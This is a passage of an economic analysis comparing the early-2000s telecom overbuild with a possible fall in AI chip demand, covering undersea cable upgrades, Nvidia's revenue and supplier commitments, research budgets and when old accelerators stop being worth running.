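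PC-1 followed the same course in the Pacific. In 2003 it had 180 gigabits per second lit, with an expected limit of 640. By 2008 new equipment in the landing stations had raised its capacity to 1.98 terabits, in a six-month project that didn't interrupt traffic, according to Converge Digest. About half of that capacity was on the two ocean crossings. NTT Communications' *NTT Com to Acquire Pacific Crossing Limited* (2009) gives the capacity as 3.2 terabits. Coherent receivers were too new to explain most of this growth, so ordinary equipment improvements also enlarged the overhang.

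### TAT-14 and the end of a cable's useful life

TAT-14, a cable ring linking the United States to five European countries, opened in 2001. It had cost $1.4 billion and could carry 1.3 terabits per second, or 640 gigabits if operators kept half in reserve for breaks, according to Lightwave's *TAT-14 undersea cable system completes final phase* (2001). Each of its two Atlantic crossings had four fiber pairs with 16 wavelengths of 10 gigabits:

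2 crossings × 4 pairs × 16 wavelengths × 10 = 1,280 gigabits per second

In 2011 seven of the cable's owners hired Mitsubishi Electric to raise the speed of each wavelength to 40 gigabits per second. The company expected this to increase the cable's maximum capacity sevenfold, to about 9 terabits per second. Faster wavelengths account for only a fourfold gain, so the rest must have come from fitting more wavelengths into each fiber.

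TAT-14's operators could increase its capacity from the shore because its underwater amplifiers boosted light at any data rate. The first transatlantic fiber cable, TAT-8, had underwater regenerators built for one data rate. Its operators retired it in 2002, when its whole capacity of 560 megabits per second was less than 6% of what one new wavelength could carry.

The owners of the transatlantic cable TAT-14 shut it down in December 2020, after 19 years, although such cables are designed to last at least 25. They had lit only about a third of its capacity. Mauldin (2020), in *Out With the Old Cables, in With the New*, explains that a cable's economic life ends when it keeps costing more to run than it earns. Most modern cables cost less to maintain than TAT-14 and can be upgraded to at least 50 times its capacity. Even with equal upkeep, each unit of capacity on TAT-14 would have cost at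 least 50 times as much to keep running as on one of these upgraded cables.

Other cables from the boom are still useful. VSNL's purchase included TGN-Atlantic, whose owner later upgraded it with Ciena's coherent equipment by changing only the terminals, according to Converge Digest. TeleGeography's *Tata TGN-Pacific* (2024) covers the Pacific part of the same network, which cost $1.7 billion and opened in December 2002. In 2024 Tata had lit seven of the 16 fiber pairs on its two main crossings and was using 11.7 of a possible 91.2 terabits per second, a potential capacity of about 5.7 terabits per second per pair. In 2000 Tyco's cable company planned at least 640 gigabits per second per pair for one of its ocean systems, according to the FCC (2000). If the Pacific cable's design was similar, its potential capacity has grown about ninefold since then.

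### How spare capacity delayed new orders

Excess capacity helps the companies that need it but reduces demand for those that build more. Undersea cables worth over $17 billion entered service in 2000 and 2001, compared with $10 billion in the six years from 2002 to 2007, a fall of about 80% in the yearly average. No new cable opened across the North Atlantic between 2003 and 2015. International bandwidth use grew more than 49-fold in roughly the first decade of that gap, so weak traffic doesn't explain the lack of orders.

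On land, long-distance carriers in the United States and Europe installed about 15 million kilometers of fiber in 2000. Lightwave's *After the fall* reports that this demand then disappeared. US fiber installation as a whole didn't match its 2000 level until at least 2011, when companies laid 19 million miles. Much of the new fiber went to buildings and towns that the old cables didn't reach. Idle fiber between Chicago and Denver can't replace a cable to a new office in Kansas, so installation took longest to recover on the long-distance routes that carriers had overbuilt.

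A carrier can use wavelengths that are already lit but idle without buying new lasers. But it has to buy a full set of equipment to use unlit fiber, so this fiber created some demand for components once traffic had caught up. Laser Focus World predicted in early 2003 that sales of terminal equipment would recover first, as carriers lit the fiber.

Upgrades also removed some of that demand. In the 48-pair example, the carrier avoids lighting 12 extra pairs by using coherent equipment. On a 1,600-kilometer route with 19 amplifier sites and one amplifier for each direction, it needs 456 fewer amplifiers (12 × 19 × 2). Spare capacity also hurt products designed to fit more traffic into a fiber. By early 2003, NTT was essentially the only buyer of equipment for the L band, the second range of wavelengths that erbium can amplify.

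### Idle factories

By February 2002 Corning had idled fiber plants and laid off 12,000 people, according to Fordahl. Fiber sales outside China fell 46% between 2000 and 2003, leaving roughly half of the boom's production capacity without orders. A fiber plant is probably the easiest kind of optical factory to restart, because standard fiber changes little in five years.

Laser factories are harder to keep idle than fiber. Laser designs typically lasted only about three years, so a line that closed in 2002 and reopened in 2007 would have been set up for an obsolete product. Unlike unlit fiber, it would also have needed experienced process engineers to restore its yields, and many companies had let theirs go.

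The sale prices of whole component divisions are the best evidence of what idle factories were worth. Avanex, for example, paid about $63.5 million for Alcatel Optronics and part of Corning's photonics business. The deal also included designs, staff and a supply agreement, so the machines must have accounted for even less. Nearly every company that could use a laser maker's tools was cutting back at the same time, which would have pushed resale prices down further.

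There seems to be no public record of what the machines from most closed optical plants sold for at auction, or of how many later manufacturers used them, so it's hard to say whether cheap equipment helped new companies. Many surviving companies moved assembly to Asia instead of reopening old plants, so the recovery after 2003 depended partly on factories there. Installed fiber can't be moved, which is one reason so much of it was still in place when demand returned.

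### Mirror switches

Designs cost even less to store than fiber, since a patent or a drawing needs no maintenance. The optical switch that steers light with tiny mirrors is a good test of how well stored designs stay useful. A beam from one fiber hits a mirror smaller than a pinhead and reflects to a second mirror, which aims it into another fiber. The switch changes the connection by applying a voltage that tilts both mirrors.

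In March 2000 Nortel agreed to pay $3.25 billion in shares for Xros, a start-up developing a large switch that used mirrors to redirect light. Carriers expected hundreds of wavelengths to meet at major junctions, and a mirror switch could reroute them without converting each one to an electrical signal and back. After the bust, few carriers had that many wavelengths to reroute. JDS Uniphase gave up its plant for making chips with tiny moving parts, though simpler devices for blocking or redirecting wavelengths survived.

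Google revived the idea in its data centers. *Mission Apollo* (2022) describes a layer of optical switches that Google uses to connect parts of a data center. The layer combines mirror switches, WDM transmitters and receivers, and circulators. The circulators let one fiber carry light in both directions, which halves the number of switch connections a two-way link needs.

A mirror reflects a 400-gigabit signal as easily as a 10-gigabit one, so Google can keep the switch when it installs faster transmitters, much as a carrier keeps its fiber. *Mission Apollo* lists quick adoption of new optics among the benefits, along with low cost and the ability to expand and rearrange the network. The mirrors take milliseconds to move, which is far too slow for directing individual packets of data, so they suit connections that stay in place for a while. Data centers have many such connections, but a carrier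 in 2002 had little reason to rearrange wavelengths it wasn't using.

The idea clearly carried over, though without most of the firms that had worked on it. Google had never been a telecom system maker, and it designed the switch around its own data centers. There is much weaker evidence that people and detailed designs carried over. *Mission Apollo* thanks Google's own teams and unnamed industry partners, some of whom may well have trained at companies from the boom. But Google still needed new transmitters, circulators and control software to make the switch useful, so the shelved designs saved it at most part of the work. Patents filed in 2000 would also have expired by about 2020, leaving the original investors little to collect even if Google's engineers had closely copied the patented designs.

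## Whether AI chips would keep improving after a fall in demand

Demand for AI accelerators could fall in a market collapse, with buyers cutting every kind of AI spending much as carriers cut theirs after 2000. It could also fall because of a training halt, if a law, an agreement or their own decision stopped developers from training more capable models. People would still use existing models, which is called inference, and chip makers would keep the customers who pay for it.

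### How much demand each shock would remove

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI accelerators, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026. About 93% of this came from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), so a collapse in that market would threaten nearly all of the company's revenue.

Nvidia's sales have grown so fast that they would crash if buyers just went back to what they spent a year earlier. Its data-center revenue rose from about $51 billion to $107.6 billion a quarter in that time, so a return to the old level would remove 49% of its total revenue. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) divides the data-center figure between two groups of buyers. Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centers, spent $60.1 billion. Smaller AI cloud companies,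 industrial firms and other businesses spent $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year before. If only this second group returned to its old level, Nvidia would lose about $31 billion a quarter, or 27% of its revenue.

The effect of a training halt is harder to estimate because chip makers don't publish separate sales figures for training and inference. Nvidia (2026) says in its annual report that inference has overtaken training as the dominant workload. If sales follow the same pattern, training accounts for less than half of data-center revenue, or under $54 billion a quarter. Without that revenue, Nvidia would still take in at least $62 billion, more than its total revenue of $57 billion a year earlier.

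Nvidia has an interest in stressing inference, since customers who earn money from their chips look more likely to buy again. Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model practices tasks, much of the computing goes to running the model.

The first year of a halt would probably be worse than these figures imply, because developers could switch their training chips to inference instead of buying new ones. Suppose the industry has 100 units of chips, 40 for training and 60 for inference, and both uses grow 50% a year.

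| Year | Orders without a halt | Chips needed for inference | Orders after a halt | Fall in orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 75 | 135 | 35 | 53% |
| 3 | 112.5 | 202.5 | 67.5 | 40% |

In the first year the 100 existing units are more than enough, so nobody orders anything. Orders then recover but stay 40% below what they would have been. If use doubled every year, orders would be 80% lower than otherwise in the first year and 40% lower in the second.

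The example assumes that training chips work equally well for inference and that a halt in training wouldn't change how much people use AI. But use might grow more slowly if models stopped improving. Investors have also priced AI companies on the expectation of better models, so a halt could easily set off a market collapse.

### Who is paying for the chips

In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported capital spending plans for the year of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is up to about $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Some of this is not for AI, and much of the AI spending pays for buildings and power equipment. A return to 2025 spending would be a cut of about 45%, close to the fall that RHK expected in North American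 carriers' spending between 2000 and 2002.

AI spending has also risen more steeply than telecom spending did. *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (九万里, 2026), a Chinese commentary on whether AI will repeat the internet bubble, reports that US investment in telecom equipment grew from $62 billion in 1996 to $135 billion in 2000. That is an average of 21% a year, whereas the four companies plan an 80% increase in one year.

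Nvidia depends on a few buyers about as heavily as JDS Uniphase did. Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026. JDS Uniphase's three largest customers accounted for the same combined share, 36%, in fiscal 2001. Some of Nvidia's direct customers build servers for other companies, so these figures don't show who ends up with the chips.

The biggest buyers of AI chips are in much better financial health than the new carriers were. 九万里 argues that Microsoft, Google and Amazon can pay for AI out of their other businesses, and that they can postpone projects if returns disappoint, whereas many dot-com firms ran out of money. This is a good reason to expect fewer bankruptcies, but a chip maker loses the order whether its customer goes bankrupt or postpones a project. In 2002, BellSouth was in no danger of bankruptcy but still cut its budget twice.

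Debt matters less in the AI build-out than it did in telecom, though it is growing. *The Capex Cycle*, a research note from June 2026, found that companies were paying for the build-out mostly from operating cash flow. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* reported that by October the spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more on running and expanding their businesses than those businesses brought in.

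Some borrowers worried lenders well before that. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default more than doubled in the fall of 2025, after the company issued $18 billion of bonds, according to ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it’s a data center debt bomb* (2025). Some borrowing is also hard to see in company accounts. A separate company called Beignet holds the debt for one of Meta's projects, so it isn't on Meta's balance sheet.

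### Suppliers that invest in their customers

The AI industry most closely resembles telecom in how suppliers finance their own customers. In this practice, often called circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a company that then promises to buy from it. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes the International Monetary Fund's review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue, or 68 cents of financing for each dollar of promised sales. If a funded company gets into trouble, its backers lose both expected sales and money on their investment, as Lucent did with Winstar.

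Nvidia put $17.5 billion, about 8% of its revenue, into private companies and infrastructure funds in fiscal 2026. Some of the money went to AI developers that use its chips. Lucent's lending commitments had reached about 19% of a year's sales by March 2000, so Nvidia looked more cautious.

Nvidia's commitments to its customers are now probably larger, relative to revenue, than Lucent's were. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, of which $390 billion is for supplies. If the remaining $150 billion is all for customers, it equals about four months of Nvidia's current revenue, compared with a little over two months for Lucent. The comparison is loose, because buying a customer's shares is different from lending to it, and some of the money may pay for computing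 that Nvidia rents from its own customers for research.

### Whether AI earns enough to support the orders

Some new carriers finished their networks before they had customers. AI companies have customers, but people disagree about whether they pay enough.

The investor Harris Kupperman estimated that the AI data centers due to be built in 2025 would depreciate by $40 billion a year while bringing in $15–20 billion of revenue, according to Futurism's *Cloud Burn*. Revenue would then cover 38–50% of depreciation. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, published by the research newsletter Exponential View, find that revenue covers 143% of cost, but they compare all AI infrastructure revenue with the yearly cost of all the data centers in service in late 2026.

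The two estimates are more than a year apart and cover different things. Kupperman was forecasting the early revenue of new sites, and AI revenue has grown a lot since. Exponential View's estimate is better evidence about the present, but it doesn't show where the money comes from. When an AI developer pays a cloud company with money it raised from investors, the cloud company records revenue even if the developer is losing money. If more than about 30% of infrastructure revenue came from such payments, the rest would not cover the costs (143% × 0.7 = 100%).

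The future looks much less secure. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue has to grow 64% a year, to 2.7 times its current level in two years, to cover the data centers that companies have committed to for that period. Without growth, revenue would cover 37% of the cost, and with 30% annual growth it would cover 63%. Internet traffic was doubling every year in the late 1990s, and that still wasn't enough to fill the networks carriers had built.

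The technology writer Ed Zitron is more pessimistic in *This Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble* (Zitron, 2026). The essay opens at a consumer electronics show, where Zitron found companies presenting AI gadgets that were useless or did nothing new. This is fair evidence against the gadgets but little evidence about accelerator orders, because Nvidia identifies software-writing agents as the first big business use of AI.

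Gildea found about 200 technology booms over three centuries that required a physical build-out, and three-quarters of them ended in a bust, which supports the critics. As in those busts, investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for part of the construction. Unlike them, AI gained paying customers early. Warren and Gildea also point out that buyers can still cut orders for chips that haven't been delivered, which makes the 64% figure the most relevant one for chip makers.

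### Chip stocks fell while sales rose

Chip stocks fell more than 10% in both October and November 2026, their first consecutive monthly falls of that size since 2008 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). The combined loss was more than 19% (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). The PHLX index of chip companies then climbed back above 10,000, but fell 6.4% the next day, December 4 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*).

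Chip companies' share prices can fall while their orders hold up. One sharp drop, on October 15, came days after TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, reported 41% revenue growth driven by AI demand (24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026)). Nvidia then reported sales 20% higher than in the previous quarter. It also raised its forecast of revenue growth in fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027, to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

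Nvidia expects sales of $130 billion this quarter, up 12%, but the quarter has an extra week. If it has 14 weeks instead of 13, sales per week would rise only about 4%. Companies often give cautious forecasts, so the low figure may mean very little.

Telecom shares also fell before sales did. JDS Uniphase's market value peaked in the summer of 2000, but its quarterly sales kept rising until December. Strong sales in November 2026 therefore don't rule out a fall in orders in 2027. Falling share prices can even cause a fall in orders, because AI developers that can't sell more shares at a good price have less to spend on computing. According to 九万里, Anthropic's newly listed shares fell below their issue price on the fourth day of trading.

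### An illustration from Nvidia's accounts

JDS Uniphase's research spending fell 71% in four years, almost as steeply as its revenue. Nvidia's latest annual report, for the year to January 25, 2026, can help illustrate, but not forecast, whether Nvidia would have to make similar cuts if demand fell.

Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on research, or 8.6% of its $215.9 billion revenue. The table applies two falls from the telecom bust to Nvidia's revenue. One is 35%, the largest fall that RHK expected in worldwide component sales in 2001. The other is 78%, the fall in JDS Uniphase's revenue between fiscal 2001 and 2005. The last row assumes that Nvidia's gross margin stays at 71.1% and that all its other operating expenses stay the same.

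| Billions of dollars a year | Fiscal 2026 | After a 35% fall | After a 78% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 215.9 | 140.4 | 47.5 |
| Research at 8.6% of revenue | 18.5 | 12.0 | 4.1 |
| Extra needed to keep research at 18.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Operating profit if research stays at 18.5 | 130.4 | 76.7 | 10.7 |

A 35% fall in Nvidia's revenue would do little damage, because revenue would still be higher than the $130.5 billion of fiscal 2025. Even if the company cut research spending by the same proportion, it would spend $12.0 billion, not far below the $12.9 billion it spent in fiscal 2025.

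A 78% fall would be far more serious, but Nvidia could still afford its researchers. It held $62.6 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover the extra $14.4 billion a year for just over four years. It might not need this money, because it would still make a profit at its current gross margin. It would lose money only if the margin fell below 49%. At 30%, the top of the usual range for optical component makers in 2008, it would lose about $8.8 billion a year, and the cash would last seven years.

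Nvidia's commitments to suppliers are a much bigger threat than the cost of research. In January 2026 it had promised to buy $95.2 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, nearly all of it within a year. After a 78% fall in sales, it would need only about $13.7 billion of that. If suppliers insisted on payment for the other $81.5 billion, the bill would exceed Nvidia's cash reserve. Nvidia could cancel or reschedule some of these purchases under its agreements, so it would probably pay less. It had the same problem on a smaller scale in 2025, when new US export rules cut off sales of one chip to China and cost it $4.5 billion in unwanted stock and purchase obligations.

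The danger has grown since January. Nvidia's purchase commitments rose to $279 billion and then to $390 billion by October. Nvidia spent about $29 billion that quarter on making what it sold. At that rate, it had promised to buy more than three years' worth of supplies, or nearly two years' worth if sales grow as it expects. *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that most of an earlier increase was for memory chips and that even Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had apparently begun to doubt that the strategy could last.

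### Whether Nvidia would choose to protect research

In 2005, JDS Uniphase also had enough cash to pay for years of research, but it kept cutting its research staff. A company with enough money can still cut research if its managers see no market for the results.

There are some reasons to expect Nvidia to keep funding research for longer. Its research spending has grown more slowly than its sales, so it doesn't have to fall as fast as they do. It went from 9.9% of revenue in fiscal 2025 to 8.6% in fiscal 2026 and 7.7% in the quarter to April 2026, when it was $6.3 billion. Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October, about three times its total operating expenses, and it could stop doing that before laying off any engineers. Competitors that want to overtake it also give it a reason to keep spending on research.

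Businesses outside AI would help fund chip research less than other businesses did at some optical firms, but more than their share of sales suggests. Nvidia sold $8.2 billion of products outside data centers in the quarter to October, or 7% of revenue. At the company's average gross margin, these sales would bring in about $6 billion in gross profit, nearly enough to cover its whole research budget for the April quarter. Some of that research would presumably have to be on products for games and cars.

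Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta all design their own AI chips and have far larger businesses to fund the work. Those businesses may not protect chip research in a slump, because JDS Uniphase's pigments and Nortel's wireless equipment did more to keep those companies alive than to keep their optical researchers employed. But hyperscalers design chips partly to lower their own costs, and they would still want to do that in a slump. Chip start-ups would be in the weakest position. Optical start-ups lasted only as long as their investors' money, and there is no obvious reason AI chip start-ups would do better.

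### Cheaper computing without faster chips

After 2001, optical engineers gave up on speed records and worked on equipment that saved carriers money or ran on lines the carriers already had. AI chip makers have already moved partly in this direction. In its annual report, Nvidia promotes its systems largely on the cost per token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. It cites tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which Nvidia's GB300 systems cost up to 35 times less per token than the previous generation and did up to 50 times as much work per megawatt. These are best cases, and the gains were largest on tasks that need very quick answers.

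A slump would change which chip improvements buyers value most. When data centers can't get enough electricity, buyers want chips that do more work per megawatt. A company with half-empty buildings has power to spare, so it would care more about the price of the chip. It would also want chips that fit its existing racks and cooling systems. Nvidia has been moving from smaller servers to complete data-center systems, so it might have to redesign its products for customers who only want to replace a few parts.

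Nvidia, which now introduces a new design every year, could also do so less often. Switching to every two years would save a good deal of money, and customers with idle chips would have little reason to object, but the amount of computing a dollar buys would increase more slowly.

AI chip prices could fall a long way even if the chips didn't improve. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's production costs were only about 25% of its revenue. If competition in a slump pushed its gross margin from 74.8% down to 50% and its costs stayed the same, its prices would halve and buyers would get twice as much computing per dollar. At a margin of 30%, they would get 2.8 times as much. Optical component makers had no such margins to cut, since many of them were already losing money.

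This gain could happen only once, but it might make price-performance, the usual measure of progress in AI hardware, improve quickly in the first years of a bust. Anyone tracking only prices could then miss a slowdown in the underlying technology.

A training halt would push chip makers even harder toward cheap inference, because their customers would buy chips only for inference. Chip makers would have less reason to build the very fast connections that let thousands of chips train one model together, and more reason to improve memory and cost per token. Those two would probably keep improving, because customers would pay for the improvements.

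### Why AI can't borrow from silicon as easily as optics did

Optical companies bought so few chips that their collapse after 2001 made no difference to chip factories. Computer and phone makers kept paying for better chips.

AI accelerators are made of the same kind of silicon as other chips, but AI is now one of the leading customers for the most advanced silicon. TSMC's growth and the size of Nvidia's orders show this. Nvidia is also helping to pay for factories further down the supply chain. In 2026 it announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to add capacity for substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of a computer. In its annual report, Nvidia warns that supply shortages will hold back its sales of gaming chips, so the older markets are now competing with AI for parts.

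The cost of a new manufacturing process is mostly fixed, which makes the loss of a big customer painful for everyone else:

development cost per wafer = total development cost ÷ number of wafers

Suppose, with invented figures, that a process costs $20 billion to develop and the manufacturer expects to sell 4 million wafers, half of them for AI. Each wafer then has to contribute $5,000 toward the development cost. If AI orders fall by 78%, the manufacturer sells only 2.44 million wafers, and each has to contribute about $8,200. The manufacturer can charge phone makers more, accept a loss, or wait longer before developing the next process. In 2002, losing every optical order would have barely changed the amount each wafer had to contribute.

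AI chips would probably improve more slowly rather than stop improving. Sales of phones and computers funded new chipmaking processes for many years before AI became a major source of demand, and those sales would continue. AI chips could go back to using technology developed for those markets, as optics did, but they would improve only as fast as those markets could support.

Parts that few other industries use are more vulnerable. Unlike phones and ordinary computers, accelerators need stacks of very fast memory right beside the processor. If AI orders collapsed, the makers of this memory would have few other customers to fund the next version. Optical components would also be vulnerable, because companies such as Lumentum now rely on AI data centers for much of their growth.

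A fall in demand would take time to slow the improvement of AI chips. Nvidia has named the designs that follow its current Rubin chips, and TSMC has to develop each process years before selling chips made with it, so much of the work behind the next few years' improvement is already under way. If demand fell in 2027, the clearest slowdown might come around 2030. Similarly, US optical patents kept rising through 2002, after the telecom bust, because of research done during the boom.

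The type of shock matters most here. After a training halt, inference would still be a large and probably growing market for advanced silicon. Revenue from it could keep funding new manufacturing processes, after a gap while developers used their old training chips for inference. A market collapse would remove both training and inference orders, leaving AI chips dependent on the slower markets.

### Whether AI could make chip research cheaper

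Unlike optical engineers in 2002, chip designers may be able to keep doing the same research with far fewer people. Google has used AI to lay out parts of its own accelerators for several years, and AI agents can now write and check much of the code that describes a chip's circuits.

The total saving depends on how much of a research budget goes on work that AI can do:

remaining cost = (1 − s) + s ÷ k

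Here s is the share of the research budget that AI can help with, and k is how many times cheaper it makes that work. If AI can help with 60% of Nvidia's research and makes that work three times cheaper, the remaining cost is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 of the original, so the $18.5 billion program would cost $11.1 billion. If Nvidia kept research at a constant share of revenue, it would spend $12.0 billion after a 35% fall in revenue, which would cover the program, but only $4.1 billion after a 78% fall, which would not. Even if AI did its 60% at no cost, the rest would cost $7.4 billion.

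Chip development also includes making test chips, measuring them and finding out why they fail. AI probably helps least at factories developing new manufacturing processes, where engineers have to run wafers through the machines and wait for the results. Optical companies had the same trouble with yields. AI-assisted design would therefore do more to keep chip design improving than to replace the money that AI customers now put into manufacturing.

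Nvidia's research is becoming less dependent on salaries. In fiscal 2026 its research spending on computing and infrastructure rose 79%, while its research spending on pay and benefits rose 29%. The company doesn't disclose how much of this computing went to designing chips and how much to training its own AI models, so the figures are only weak evidence that AI is replacing design work. They do suggest that a glut of computing would lower part of Nvidia's research costs, because cloud companies would have to charge less for the computing it rents from them.

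After a training halt, chip designers could keep finding better ways to use their existing AI tools, but they couldn't expect the tools themselves to improve as quickly. In a market collapse, managers might use the same tools to employ fewer engineers and keep the savings. JDS Uniphase did something similar when it merged overlapping research programs, which left it with a smaller budget and no extra research.

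## Whether idle AI chips and data centers would stay useful

If new AI chips improved more slowly after a fall in demand, the chips already installed would take longer to become obsolete. Whether anyone would keep running them would depend on how long they last, what they cost to run and what customers would pay for computing.

### Which parts of a data center resemble fiber

An AI data center's building, grid connection and power supply last for decades, like a telecom network's ducts and fiber, while its accelerators age quickly, like the network's lasers and receivers.

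*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports how long the operators of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, use each of its parts.

| Part | Life at Jean Zay | Telecom counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Already over 50 years old | Ducts |
| Power equipment | 25 years | Fiber |
| Cooling | 20 years | Fiber |
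| Accelerators | 5–6 years of heavy use, then several of lighter use | Lasers and receivers |

A public laboratory has less reason than a cloud company to replace a working chip, so the accelerator figure is probably somewhat too high.

Old fiber could carry almost any new signal, but a data center built for older chips may not suit new ones. According to *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, Nvidia's B200 needs liquid cooling, so most data centers designed for air cooling would need a complete refit. A company that has filled a building with accelerators has also already bought the part that ages fastest, whereas a carrier with unlit fiber had not.

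The grid connection is probably the part of an AI data center most like telecom fiber. Telecom Ramblings' *AI's Workaround Economy* reports waits of 6 to 18 months for data-center space with power, and says power companies need a year or two to bring new plants online. *Placing the Bust*, from SynMax, which sells satellite data on construction sites, argues that because of this kind of scarcity, a glut would hit chips but not the grid. AI causes much of the scarcity, though, so a crash would make grid connections cheaper too, which weakens the argument. But a spare grid connection, unlike a spare accelerator, would still be useful to a factory.

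### How long accelerators last

Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, writes that data-center GPUs last one to three years because of constant use and heat. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces this claim to a single post from 2024 that quoted an unnamed Alphabet architect.

Cloud companies have kept chips for much longer. By Zeoli's count, Google shut down its last P100s nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. Individual cards were often younger, since companies keep buying a chip after its launch. Firmer evidence comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran 27,756 V100s for five and a half years at over 80% utilization. Only 0.4% of them had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct.

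People often quote a failure rate of 9% a year, as McNulty (2026) does in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*. It comes from a 54-day training run at Meta on 16,384 H100s, in which faulty GPUs and their memory caused 220 stoppages:

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9% a year

Zeoli objects that Meta was counting interruptions, most of which end with a restart. On Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, technicians replaced only 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements in 146 days, so it could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

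Errors that don't destroy a chip can still cause downtime. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that each of Delta's GPU nodes was available 99.5% of the time, which means about seven minutes of downtime a day. They project that larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cover failures.

Used chips can be reliable too. Cao, Guo and colleagues (*DumpsterCluster*, 2026) built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100 GPUs and ran it for a year. They logged 58 incidents, fixed 50 with resets, and replaced one GPU, two network cards and five CPUs. They had tested the GPUs beforehand and discarded the weak ones, which would be harder for someone buying a whole data center.

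Physical failure therefore seems unlikely to end most chips' usefulness in the first six years or so. Accountants assume roughly the same useful life. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists the periods over which companies spread the cost of their servers.

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some | Cut some from six to five in 2025 |
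| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Raised most to 5.5 in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated |
| CoreWeave, an AI cloud company | Six years | Raised from five in 2023 |

On the same day, Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its hardware would stay useful and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon cited the pace of AI development, and its change lowered its 2025 profit by $1.0 billion. Meta's change raised its profit by $2.59 billion. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). Burry may be right about the profits, but the useful life a company assigns to a chip in its accounts doesn't affect whether the chip is worth running.

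### The price at which an old chip shuts down

An owner should keep running a chip as long as:

price per unit of computing × units per hour > electricity and upkeep per hour

What an owner paid for a chip doesn't affect whether it's worth running, because shutting it down won't bring the money back. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, Odlyzko describes the same thing in Britain's first railway crash. Investors lost their money, but nearly all the lines stayed in use because fares covered the running expenses.

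This example applies the rule to two Nvidia chips, the A100, launched in 2020, and the B200, from 2024. The unit of computing is a million tokens from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model. Cao and colleagues ran this model on groups of eight chips of each type and measured about 1,080 tokens a second per A100 and about 4,630 per B200.

The A100 draws 400 watts and the B200 up to 1,200. *Beyond Benchmarks (2025)* suggests multiplying a chip's power by at least 1.3 to allow for cooling and other losses. The example uses a Swiss electricity price of 125.2 euros per megawatt-hour from *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures (2025)*, or 14.4 cents per kilowatt-hour at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. Zeoli puts the rent for an A100's data center space at $0.36 an hour. The example assumes that space costs three times as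 much for a B200, which can draw three times the power, and that both chips are always busy.

| | A100, already installed | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Million tokens per hour | 3.9 | 16.7 |
| Electricity per hour | $0.07 | $0.22 |
| Space and upkeep per hour | $0.36 | $1.08 |
| Running cost per million tokens | $0.11 | $0.08 |
| Purchase cost per million tokens | Already paid | $0.10 |

The purchase cost is $75,000, a B200's share of a complete system, spread over five years. A prospective buyer therefore needs to earn at least 18 cents per million tokens, while an existing owner needs only 8 cents to keep the chip running.

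Cao and colleagues cite a market price of 88 cents for this model, at which every operator makes money. If the price drops to 15 cents, nobody buys a new B200, but an old A100 still earns about 15 cents an hour more than it costs to run. Operators shut down their A100s when the price falls below 11 cents. At 10 cents only the B200s already installed are running, and below 8 cents they stop too.

These thresholds depend heavily on the cost of the space. An owner with a paid-off building and no other tenant saves almost nothing by emptying it, so the A100's only real cost is electricity, and its shutdown price falls from 11 cents to 2. Having too few customers raises the shutdown price, to as much as 22 cents for an A100 that is busy half the time. The comparison also somewhat favors the B200, because Cao and colleagues tested it with newer software.

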